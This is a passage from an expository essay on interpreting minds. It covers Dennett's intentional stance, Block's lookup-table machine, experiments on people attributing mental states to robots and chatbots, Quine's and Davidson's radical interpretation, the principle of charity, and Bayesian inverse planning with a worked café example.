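We also can't tell from a real pattern what produces it. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett replied by making almost the same stripes in a different way. He scattered black dots so that they were thickest around five centres. Then he repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step specified where an edge should go. He suggests that people's beliefs may likewise look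 sharper than anything in their brains because people state them in words, which are separate and definite. He claims only to have shown that the pattern could be real even if Fodor is wrong about the brain, not to have refuted Fodor.

### Two interpreters, two patterns

Under this test, two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the stripes and accepts that he will be wrong about a quarter of the dots. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as error, so he is wrong about only 5 per cent. By Shannon's formula, Brown's remaining errors take 258 bits to specify and Jones's take 730. Brown therefore has the shorter description if he can state his extra regularity in fewer than 472 bits. If he can't, Jones has the shorter description, but Brown still makes better predictions. Dennett sees no need to call either pattern an illusion, since both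 men can get rich by betting. Jones may get richer, because his simple rule lets him place more bets.

With more dots from the same source, Brown would gain an advantage because he has to state his regularity only once. Dennett thinks that in some disagreements about people, neither interpreter would ever gain such an advantage. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella and agree about most of her beliefs and desires. When their predictions differ, each is right about equally often. Brown might correctly predict her suicide, which Jones did not expect. Jones can count that as one of his misses, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that if neither could improve his account by studying the other's successes, no further fact would settle which of them had described her real beliefs.

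Philosophers call this indeterminacy. Davidson accepts it too, but he compares it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, two scales that describe the same facts. The comparison does not fit Brown and Jones, who expected different things to happen. But Dennett describes only a possible case, and in *True Believers* he called such rivalries practically negligible for human beings. A long coded message rarely has several unrelated solutions, though a short one may, and an interpreter who knows somebody well has as much evidence to work with as a codebreaker with a very long message.

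### Thermostats and lookup tables

If being predictable is all it takes to have beliefs, many things seem to have them. Dennett's example is the lectern he is speaking from. If we suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and invented the beliefs to match, so they gave us no new predictions.

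A thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett grants it a few very thin beliefs. They are hardly about heat, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody connected it differently. But if engineers gave it a camera that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do and give us more reason to say that its states are about the temperature of the room. Dennett sees only a difference of degree between the thermostat and us, though a very large one.

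Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that this concedes too much. He proposes a "unity condition": we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Imagine a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That sentence covers everything it does, and adding that it wants food explains nothing more. A predator, by contrast, stalks, digs, waits or gives chase in response to sights, sounds and smells that have no single feature in common. These episodes are united by the fact that each time it does something likely to get it food. We can then predict that it will go after a rabbit, even when we can't say how.

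Animals make mistakes, so Bennett doesn't require that food always be there. The situation only has to resemble, to the animal's senses, others in which the same behaviour would bring food. A thermostat set to 65 degrees doesn't meet his condition, because "below 65 degrees it closes the switch" describes everything it does.

The condition is stricter than Dennett's official view, but it agrees with his own test for patterns. Mentioning wants makes a description of the thermostat's behaviour longer but makes a description of the predator's much shorter. Bennett accepts that the justification for attributing wants comes in degrees but adds that in some cases there is none, which seems the better answer to the problem of the thermostat.

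Bennett's condition doesn't help with a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine stores the list. When somebody types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Its answers would be as varied and sensible as a person's, so it would satisfy Bennett's condition and the intentional stance would work. But the machine only looks things up, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

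One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If the person typing had only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each of a hundred turns, the table would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett makes a related point about brains. Because they are finite and fast yet cope with an almost unlimited range of situations, he infers that they must represent things in some compact and general way. Any real system that kept up such a conversation would therefore almost certainly work differently from the machine Block describes.

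Block can accept all this, because he was asking what intelligence is, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. An interpretationist must then either say that the table would have beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside. The second choice is more plausible, but it gives up the claim that successful prediction is all there is to believing. In practice, the objection matters most when interpreters can look inside the system, as they can with language models, and check how much of its behaviour comes from stored answers.

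### Attributing too much

Mentalistic language is so easy to use that people typically err by attributing too much mind to things. For example, an electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, and this description helped to protect a water pump.

In the classic experiment, from 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what had happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The rest told stories about living beings, usually people, who fought, hid or chased one another. Later work, which Bossema cites in a study of robot movement, found that changes of speed and direction are crucial to such impressions.

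The students had some reason to describe the film as a fight. Heider and Simmel had made it to look like one, and a story about a fight is far shorter than a list of positions. The students presumably also knew that triangles don't get angry. The experiment shows how readily people describe moving shapes this way, but it doesn't show how literally they mean it.

Experiments with robots have begun to separate the factors that prompt people to take the intentional stance. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026), 664 Americans read about a man or a robot offering a driver a free parking space. A picture showed either the man or one of five robots, which ranged from a machine with hardly any human features to a near-copy of the man. In half the cases, the man or robot also offered the driver $10 to park there. Participants then explained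 the offer in their own words, and coders marked whether they mentioned intentions, desires or beliefs, or else programming and faults.

People explained the human's behaviour in terms of mental states more often than any robot's, but the five robots did not differ reliably from one another, despite looking different. For the robots, such explanations became more common when the offer included the $10. The strange offer made people look for a motive, whereas they usually assume a fault when a vending machine gives too much change. Looking for a motive in such cases is risky, because the intentional stance provides the least basis for interpreting behaviour that makes little sense.

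What people are told about a machine can also affect the mental states they attribute to it. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a system for testing this while the robot's behaviour stays the same. A simulated wheeled robot drives around a bookshop or a small flat, and a language model describes the trip in terms of beliefs and intentions, goals and functions, or coordinates and motor commands. Researchers could show people the film alone or with one of these commentaries, and compare the mental states they attribute. The paper gives sample dialogues but no results from observers, so it doesn't yet show that the wording has an effect. One dialogue shows how little basis such wording can have in the robot itself. When the user remarked that the robot looked dirty, it replied that it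 seemed to need a wash and would go to the sink.

The best evidence for a measured effect of framing concerns chatbots. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three videos lasting under five minutes. The videos gave the same explanation of how language models learn from data, but then one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions, following Dennett's three stances. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the models had each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

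The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings of emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15, while ratings of bodily capacities hardly changed. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video. A second experiment nine months later, with 604 people, again found higher ratings after the companion video.

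The difference is about a third of a point. It doesn't prove that anyone attributed too much mind to the models, since that depends on what the models can do. But the participants had seen no new behaviour, so the change came from how somebody had described the models. Attributing more mind didn't bring more trust, either. People who had seen the tool video trusted the models' answers more (4.77) than those who had seen the companion video (4.31).

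It is also unclear how literally people mean these attributions. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic*, asked 66 people whether the mental states they attribute to robots are real. Answers varied, and substantial proportions said yes or that they didn't know. The study was a small pilot, but it suggests that not everyone who says a robot wants something is speaking figuratively.

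Datteri (2026) doubts that studies of this kind test the intentional stance. They measure whether people attribute mental states to robots, but not whether people also take robots to be rational. Dennett's procedure needs both, because it involves predicting what an agent will do from what would be rational given its beliefs and desires. Someone might say that a robot wants to please her and still be unable to predict what it will do next.

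## Assuming that the other is mostly rational and mostly right

Dennett's procedure uses speech to fill in the details of what a person believes and wants, which works only if the interpreter understands the speech. Suppose the colleague doesn't know a word of the woman's language. He meets her outside the corner café, and she points at the door and says something. He could guess that her words meant "It's shut" if he knew she thought the café was shut, or infer that she thought so if he knew what her words meant. But he knows neither, and has to work out both from one remark.

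Her walk raised a similar problem because it depended on both a belief and a desire. What she says also depends on what her words mean, so the colleague now has a third unknown.

### Quine's field linguist

W. V. O. Quine, the philosopher who taught Davidson, studied this problem in 1960 by imagining a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit", since that is what she might have said herself. Once she has worked out which responses mean yes and no, she can test her guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The speaker assents when there is a rabbit and dissents when there is an owl. Quine called this task radical translation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he limited the linguist's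 evidence to what speakers are disposed to assent to and dissent from, because he thought behaviour could reveal all there was to meaning.

With enough tests, the linguist can predict when the speaker will assent. But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as its ear. A second linguist who thought that "gavagai" referred to undetached rabbit parts would make the same predictions.

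She might try to settle the matter by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, the word seems to refer to the whole rabbit. But she can ask this only if she has correctly translated the words for "is the same as". If they mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker would also say yes if "gavagai" referred to a rabbit part. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to devise better versions of the test. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a rival translator can always accommodate a new result by translating some other expression differently.

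Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these things "gavagai" refers to, but he still thought translation was possible. In practice the linguist will choose "rabbit", because she assumes that the speaker divides up the world much as she does. If her translations make him say one silly thing after another, she should first suspect that the translations are wrong. Neil Wilson had called a similar rule the "principle of charity" in 1959, and the name is still used.

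### Davidson's procedure

Davidson thought that a translator could succeed and still not understand anybody. Someone could learn that a German sentence means the same as a Finnish one without knowing what either of them means. His interpreter therefore has to connect the speaker's sentences with the world, by saying in what circumstances each would be true. Davidson called this radical interpretation, and it proceeds roughly as follows:

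1. The interpreter records which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. She may notice, for example, that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. She can often tell that somebody is sincerely asserting a sentence before she knows what it means.
2. She assumes that most of the beliefs he expresses are true, especially those about things that both of them can see. If it is raining, she takes him to believe that it is. Davidson called this the principle of correspondence. It provisionally settles what the speaker believes, so she can work out what he means.
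3. She also assumes that his beliefs are largely consistent, which Davidson called the principle of coherence. This helps her find his words for "not", "and" and "all", since she can't point to anything that they refer to.
4. She builds a theory with a limited number of rules about words and how they combine. For every sentence, the rules must yield a statement of when it is true, such as: "Es regnet" is true when a person says it if and only if it is raining near that person at that time. The logician Alfred Tarski had developed this kind of theory for formal languages. A list of sentences would not be enough, because speakers understand sentences they have never heard before.
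5. She checks the theory against further utterances and revises it. She may change what she thinks a word means, or decide that the speaker was wrong on some occasion.

The fourth step seems to allow absurd theories. Snow is white and grass is green, so it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. But this doesn't explain what the German sentence means. Davidson answered that the same words occur in many sentences. A theory that made "Schnee" refer to grass would fail when someone pointed at a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee".

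Correspondence and coherence together make up Davidson's principle of charity. He later called the name misleading, because the principle has nothing to do with kindness. If an interpreter found almost no truth or consistency in what somebody seemed to be saying, she would have no reason to think the sounds were a language.

### Five remarks about fruit

Suppose an interpreter is walking through a garden with a woman whose language she does not know. The interpreter has worked out that *toma* means "tomato", *frega* means "strawberry" and *mora* means "blackberry", and now wants to know what *rel* and *na* mean.

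| What the woman says | What she is pointing at | If *rel* means "red" | If *rel* means "ripe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma rel | A soft red tomato | True | True |
| Toma na rel | A hard green tomato | True | True |
| Frega rel | A soft red strawberry | True | True |
| Mora na rel | A hard red blackberry | False | True |
| Mora rel | A soft black blackberry | False | True |

After three remarks, we can reasonably guess that *rel* means "red", and *na* seems to mean "not". If *na* does mean "not", it would be incoherent to say both "Toma rel" and "Toma na rel" of the same tomato, and the woman never does.

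The fourth remark doesn't fit her translation, since the blackberry is plainly red. The interpreter could keep the translation and conclude that the woman has made a mistake, but nothing would explain the mistake, since the light is good and the woman had no difficulty with the strawberry a minute earlier. The interpreter could also change the meaning of *na*, but then she would need a new explanation of the second remark. If *rel* means "ripe", all four remarks are true, because blackberries are red before they ripen.

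The interpreter tests her two hypotheses by pointing to a black blackberry and asking "Mora rel?" The woman should agree if *rel* means "ripe" but not if it means "red". She answers "Mora rel". To keep believing that *rel* means "red", the interpreter would have to suppose that the woman mistook a red berry for one of another colour and then mistook a black berry for a red one.

The interpreter shouldn't always prefer the theory that makes the speaker right. If the woman had called only one red berry *na rel*, at dusk, and corrected herself when she held it up to a lamp, a mistake about its colour would have been the better explanation. The five remarks don't rule out "sweet" as the meaning of *rel*, though a ripe lemon would test that. Either way, the interpreter's rules already apply to sentences she hasn't heard, and they predict that the woman will say "Frega na rel" of a hard white strawberry.

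### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences that the speaker holds true, whereas Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts with only the physical facts. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the position of each particle in his body and everything that has ever reached his senses, but nothing about what Karl believes, desires or means. Lewis's problem is to derive these from the physical facts.

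He doesn't offer this as a way of getting to know anyone. He wants to know how the physical facts about Karl make it the case that he has these beliefs and not others. The answer, he argues, lies in common-sense principles about how people's beliefs, desires, words and movements fit together. He lists six:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what, by our lights, he ought to.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make it a good thing for his arm to go up then.
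- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of one another. If one of his sentences means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless there is a lion, and believes there is one when he hears somebody else say it.
- Generativity: a limited set of reasonably simple rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
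- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought that Davidson's procedure used only some of these principles and relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his history and everything he does, treating his speech as just more behaviour, and only then to work out what his sentences mean. If the woman in the garden put the black blackberries in her basket and left the red ones on the bush, Lewis would also count that as evidence. It would suggest that she cares about ripeness even if nobody yet knew what *rel* means, which seems a clear advantage of his approach. Davidson later proposed a theory that would work out beliefs, desires and meanings together.

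In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that his original statement of the problem was too individualistic. It started from the facts about Karl alone, which would make sense only if Karl were the only one of his kind.

### True beliefs or understandable ones

Lewis distinguished two versions of charity. The crude version attributes our own beliefs to Karl wherever the other principles allow. But if Karl has had misleading evidence, it would be more charitable to attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. So Lewis's improved version requires only that Karl learn from evidence roughly as we do and that his most basic values be roughly like ours. Lewis allowed for some differences even here, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

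Richard Grandy had made a similar proposal in 1973, which he called the principle of humanity. According to Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy*, we follow it by attributing to a speaker the attitudes we suppose we would have in her circumstances. These attitudes must be understandable, but they may be false.

Grandy's example shows how the two principles can lead to different interpretations. Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. If we interpret Paul so that he has as many true beliefs as possible, we should take him to believe something about the man in the garden. But Paul doesn't know that this man is there. By the principle of humanity, we should instead attribute to him two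 false beliefs about the man in front of him, that he is drinking a martini and that he is a philosopher. This is surely the right interpretation, and it also lets us predict whom Paul will go up to if he wants to talk about philosophy.

The example refutes a rule that simply maximises the number of true beliefs attributed to a speaker. It is less damaging to Davidson's considered view, because he came to say that interpreters should make speakers as intelligible as possible, which sometimes means attributing false beliefs to them. His view still differs from the principle of humanity, because he wanted to show that there is a limit to how much a person can get wrong. The principle of humanity sets no such limit, provided that we can understand how she came to be wrong. If everyone around her taught her false things about the stars, the gods and the causes of disease, she would believe them,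 and so would we in her place.

### Whether most of our beliefs could be false

Davidson argued that nobody could be wrong about almost everything. He asked how sure we can be that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. The earth is a large solid body that circles a star. If somebody believed none of the things we believe about it, we might doubt that he was thinking about the earth at all. To be wrong about the earth, he has to be right about enough else for his belief to be about the earth.

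This is persuasive for individual mistakes. The woman could mistake a red blackberry for a brown one, but only because she knows so much about berries, colours and gardens. If she seemed wrong about all of these, we would change our translation.

An interpreter who relies on charity can find only that the speaker agrees with him, and both of them may be wrong. Two people who think that the sun goes round the earth will interpret each other very successfully. To deal with this problem, Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what causes the speaker to assent to her sentences, but not what she believes or means. He would use the same method as everyone else and find her mostly right by his own standards. Since his standards are correct, she would actually be mostly right.

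Critics object that the all-knowing interpreter need not exist. The deeper problem, which Ellis raised about Davidson's view of the mind, is that the argument assumes a speaker's beliefs are the ones a charitable interpreter would attribute to her, but even an all-knowing interpreter might get her wrong.

Suppose a computer has fed a brain in a vat all its experiences since birth, and the brain has never encountered a rabbit. Davidson's interpreter would find that certain states of the computer regularly cause the brain to assent to "There's a rabbit". He could then interpret the sentence as being about those states, and it would usually be true. Many people find it easier to believe that the brain is wrong about nearly everything. This interpretation also works less well if somebody put the brain in the vat last night. Its words got their meanings from real things, so most of its beliefs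 about what is happening now are false, although it is still right about what rabbits are like.

McGinn (1986) argues in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if charity were essential to having beliefs, traditional sceptical worries about the external world could not even arise, which he thinks is absurd. Davidson regarded this consequence as a merit of his view. But we can describe a person who is deceived about nearly everything, and we need a strong argument to show that the description makes no sense. Davidson's argument is not that strong unless we already accept his account of belief.

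His point about individual mistakes still supports a more limited conclusion, which is enough for an interpreter. She can't identify what somebody is talking about while treating almost everything he says about it as false. This conclusion still allows whole systems of false belief about things nobody can easily check, such as the causes of disease before anybody knew about germs.

### People who reason badly

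The other half of charity requires people to be largely consistent, and psychologists have found many ways in which they are not. The best-known example comes from a card task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards she must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The 4 can't break the rule, whatever is on its back.

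In 1970 Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason combined the results of four experiments with tasks of this form. Only 5 of the 128 participants chose the right pair of cards. Fifty-nine chose the pair corresponding to E and 4, and 42 chose only the card corresponding to E.

Assuming a different meaning solved the problem with the blackberry, but it doesn't justify the participants' answers. If they had taken "if" to mean "if and only if", a consonant with an even number would also have broken the rule, so they would have had to turn over all four cards. At most 13 of the 128 did so. They seem to have understood the task and reasoned badly.

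In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) uses errors like these to argue against Dennett. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Explanations like this are part of everyday psychology, and we need them to decide when to blame or excuse people. Stich argues that if beliefs were by definition those an ideally rational agent would have, we could never say that anyone had miscalculated, and research such as Wason's would be incoherent.

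Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The first is that once a person contradicts himself, no description of his beliefs really makes sense, and we have to explain the lapse by how his brain works or malfunctions. Stich answers that there is nothing incoherent about a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. The second is that we add what we know about common human failings to a framework that still assumes rationality. Stich thinks this reply is better, but he doubts that anyone could say what the framework requires. For example, it is hard to know even what it means to ask whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory that vortices carry the planets around.

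Evolution does not guarantee rationality, though Dennett sometimes suggested that it does. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may be better off avoiding all similar berries, even if most are harmless. Natural selection would then favour a habit that produces mostly false beliefs about those berries.

Dennett later returned to the boy at the lemonade stand. If somebody points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, apologise and hand over the two cents. We expect this because we assume he believes he gave the right change, wants to be honest and knows he ought to be able to do such sums. According to Dennett, the moment of the slip is the only point at which we find it hard to say exactly what the boy believed. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks mistakes make the assumption of rationality useless, but it does not justify assuming that people are perfectly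 rational.

Davidson similarly answered that we can recognise an error only against a background of beliefs that make sense, so charity is compatible with local irrationality. He also tried to explain how someone can act against her own better judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to one person influencing another. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my desire causes you to want to see the flower, but it gives you no reason to want this. Davidson suggested that a desire can affect a belief in the same way within one mind, if the mind has partly separate compartments. This might explain wishful thinking, but it doesn't explain why people turn over the 4, since they have no wish for the 4 to matter.

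Wason's results fit the idea of a sensible background quite well. The experimenters could call the answers wrong only because they assumed that the participants could read the cards, had understood the instructions and were trying to get the answer right. People also do much better when the rule is familiar. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked 40 American students to imagine checking whether drinkers in a bar were old enough for what they were drinking. Twenty-nine solved this problem, but none solved the version with letters and numbers, which had the same logical form.

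Stich thinks we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. Someone who gives the wrong change doesn't puzzle us, because we make such mistakes too. He contrasts two employees at a factory. Oscar fails to prevent an explosion because he could have recognised the danger in his data only by using a theorem that nobody had yet proved, and we excuse him. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light flash but does nothing, and later says it never occurred to him to give the order. This puzzles us, and we look for a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed, but we can imagine making only Oscar's mistake.

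This is close to the principle of humanity, and it describes everyday practice better than Dennett's ideal does. Its drawback is that what counts as understandable depends on who is interpreting. In *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, Henderson (1987) treats charity as a rule for producing a first, provisional translation, which lets him keep it without denying the evidence of bad reasoning. Once the interpreter has that translation, she can find that people are irrational in particular ways. Psychologists work like this. Wason could study mistakes with "if" because he and his participants already agreed on what most of their words meant.

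### What charity leaves undecided

Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy remains even when an interpreter has all possible evidence. Suppose one interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. Another takes "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, which is a patch of the Tyrrhenian Sea, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to whatever lies 100 miles south of a city in Italy. Both conclude that "Rome is a city in Italy" is true, and if Rome were in France, both would conclude that it was false. If the second interpreter shifts every other word in the same way, they will agree about every sentence. However, neither can mix the two interpretations. If "Rome" referred to the patch of sea while "is a city in Italy" applied to cities in Italy, the sentence would be false.

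Davidson compared this indeterminacy to having two temperature scales, and he thought it just as harmless. Suppose a pan of water warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and then to 40. In Fahrenheit, it goes from 50 to 68 and then to 104. The numbers differ, but on both scales the second rise is twice the first. Davidson held that meaning is likewise what all successful interpretations share, such as which sentences are true in which circumstances and which follow from which. That "Rome" refers to the city would then be a feature of one scheme, just as the number 20 is a feature of the Celsius scale.

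Quine went further, arguing that two linguists could agree on every fact about the world and still attribute different theories of it to the same speaker, with nothing to show which linguist was right. Noam Chomsky objected that in every science the evidence fits more than one theory, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that accepting a theory of physics settles the facts about trees but still leaves open which translation is correct. His reply works only if facts about meaning have to show up in behaviour, which Chomsky had no reason to accept.

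The comparison with temperature fits another of Davidson's examples less well, in which somebody calls emeralds "blue". We could take her to mean green and be right, or to mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson said that either interpretation would do if we adjusted the rest of our interpretation to match. But more evidence would usually help us choose. If she also calls grass and limes "blue", she probably means green. If she has only read about emeralds and calls grass "green", she is probably wrong about emeralds. An interpreter should treat the case as undecided only after looking for such evidence.

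Other critics think that the interpreter's evidence leaves something out. We know what both temperature scales measure and how to convert one into the other, but a speaker seems to know something about her meaning that the interpreters don't. When she says "Rome", she means the city, and she doesn't have to observe herself to find out. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock all object that Quine's conclusion would deny her this authority over her own words.

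She can't settle the matter by telling us, because the second interpreter will apply his scheme to "I mean Rome" as well. Followers of Quine take this to show that there was nothing more for her to know. Her defenders can reply that it shows only how little an interpreter can learn from which sentences she holds true. They seem to have the better case about "Rome", since hardly anyone can seriously think she might have been talking about the sea. But they still have to explain what her knowledge consists in.

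Lewis accepted that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what individual words refer to. He also accepted that there may be no single best interpretation of somebody with confused desires, such as a compulsive thief, because no set of beliefs and desires fits all the principles perfectly. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit every principle perfectly and still differ on what somebody believes, desires or means by a whole sentence. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles.

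In the 1980s Lewis proposed another principle, which would help with individual words too. He held that some things are more natural candidates than others for what a word refers to, because they mark real similarities in the world. Rabbits would then be better candidates than undetached rabbit parts, and Rome a better one than an arbitrary patch of sea. The proposal gives the answers almost everyone wants, but behaviour alone can't justify it, because the speaker would have behaved exactly the same way if one of Quine's alternatives were correct.

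## Inferring beliefs and desires from actions

Lewis's principles connect Karl's beliefs and desires with what he does, but they contain no numbers. Psychologists have since turned one of them, that people mostly do what makes sense given what they believe and want, into a calculation. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare it to vision. A graphics program works out an image from a scene, and someone looking at the image has to work back to the scene. Similarly, a person making a plan works out what to do from her beliefs and desires, and an observer works back from what she does to the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning and present it as a precise version of Dennett's intentional stance.

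### Two rules

Inverse planning relies on Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The colleague at the window first lists the pairs of belief and desire that the woman might have, and gives each pair a probability before she sets out. He then works out how likely she would be to take the walk if she had each pair, and combines the two:

P(belief, desire | action) = P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire) / P(action)

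The vertical bar means "given". P(action) is the sum of the numerators for all the pairs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

He still needs to know how likely each pair would make the walk. If he assumed that she always does what is best by her own lights, a single odd step could rule out every explanation he had. Most models therefore use a noisy-choice rule:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

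Here exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The value of an action is what she expects to gain from it, given her beliefs, minus what she gives up to do it. The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option. If β is 2, she is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to choose an option as to choose one worth 1 less. She therefore makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Computer scientists call this softmax choice or Boltzmann rationality, the latter after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used the same formula for the energies of molecules.

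When she is unsure whether an option will work out, we multiply its value to her by the probability she assigns to success. A bun worth 5 to her counts for 1 if she thinks she has a one-in-five chance of finding it. So does a bun worth 1.25 if she thinks the chance is four in five. The rule gives the same probability of setting out in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart by watching her walk.

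### The walk to the far café

Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the woman prefers the near café and a 0.8 chance that she thinks it is open, and he treats the two as independent. Her preferred café is worth 2 to her, the other 1, and a closed one 0. She is sure the far café is open, but the walk there subtracts 0.5 from its value. He sets β at 2 and then sees her walk to the far café.

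There are four pairs of preference and belief. If she prefers the near café and thinks it is open, for example, the near café is worth 2 and the far one is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Her chance of walking to the far one is then

exp(2 × 0.5) / (exp(2 × 0.5) + exp(2 × 2)) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 54.60) = 0.047.

Repeating these steps for the other pairs completes the table. The prior is the probability before the walk, and the posterior is the probability after it.

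| She prefers | She thinks the near café is | Prior | Value of near | Value of far | Chance of this walk | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Open | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| Near | Closed | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.102 | 0.283 |
| Far | Open | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.731 | 0.175 | 0.485 |
| Far | Closed | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.057 | 0.158 |

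The products add up to about 0.36, and dividing each of them by this total gives the last column. Observing her walk raises the probability that she prefers the far café from 0.30 to 0.64 (0.485 + 0.158), and the probability that she thinks the near café is closed from 0.20 to 0.44 (0.283 + 0.158).

It has also linked them. If the colleague learns that she knew the near café was open, he can cross out the two rows in which she thinks it is closed, and the probability that she prefers the far café becomes 0.485 / (0.485 + 0.073), or 0.87. If he learns instead that she thought it was closed, the probability is 0.158 / (0.158 + 0.283), or 0.36, hardly more than before the walk. That belief would explain why she went to the far café, so he would have little reason to infer an unusual preference as well.

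A more rational woman would not be much easier to interpret. If she never made a mistake, the two probabilities after the walk would be 0.68 and 0.45, because the walk makes sense for three of the four pairs. Watching her repeat the walk would not help distinguish the second row from the third either. The walk has the same probability in both, so their odds stay at 7 to 12 however often she goes. The colleague needs a different kind of observation, such as what she does on a day when she can see people drinking coffee inside the near café.

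The calculation extends to longer stretches of behaviour. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for instance, treats each step as a new choice. The agent sees something, updates her beliefs and then chooses by the noisy rule. An observer combines the probabilities of all her steps to obtain a joint probability for her goal and everything she believed along the way.

### Aliens in a maze

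To test whether people's judgements follow this pattern, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 99 short films of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some films it had a gap. Each film paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

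People considered what the alien could have done but didn't. When it went around a wall with no gap, they thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal, since the route was the shortest way to either. When it took the same route past a wall with a gap, they rated B much lower, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning. In one, the alien has a single fixed goal, in another its goal may change on the way, and in the third it may visit an intermediate stop first. They also tried a rule of thumb based only on the alien's last step, in which the inferred goal is whichever one the alien moved towards.

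In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four trips and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
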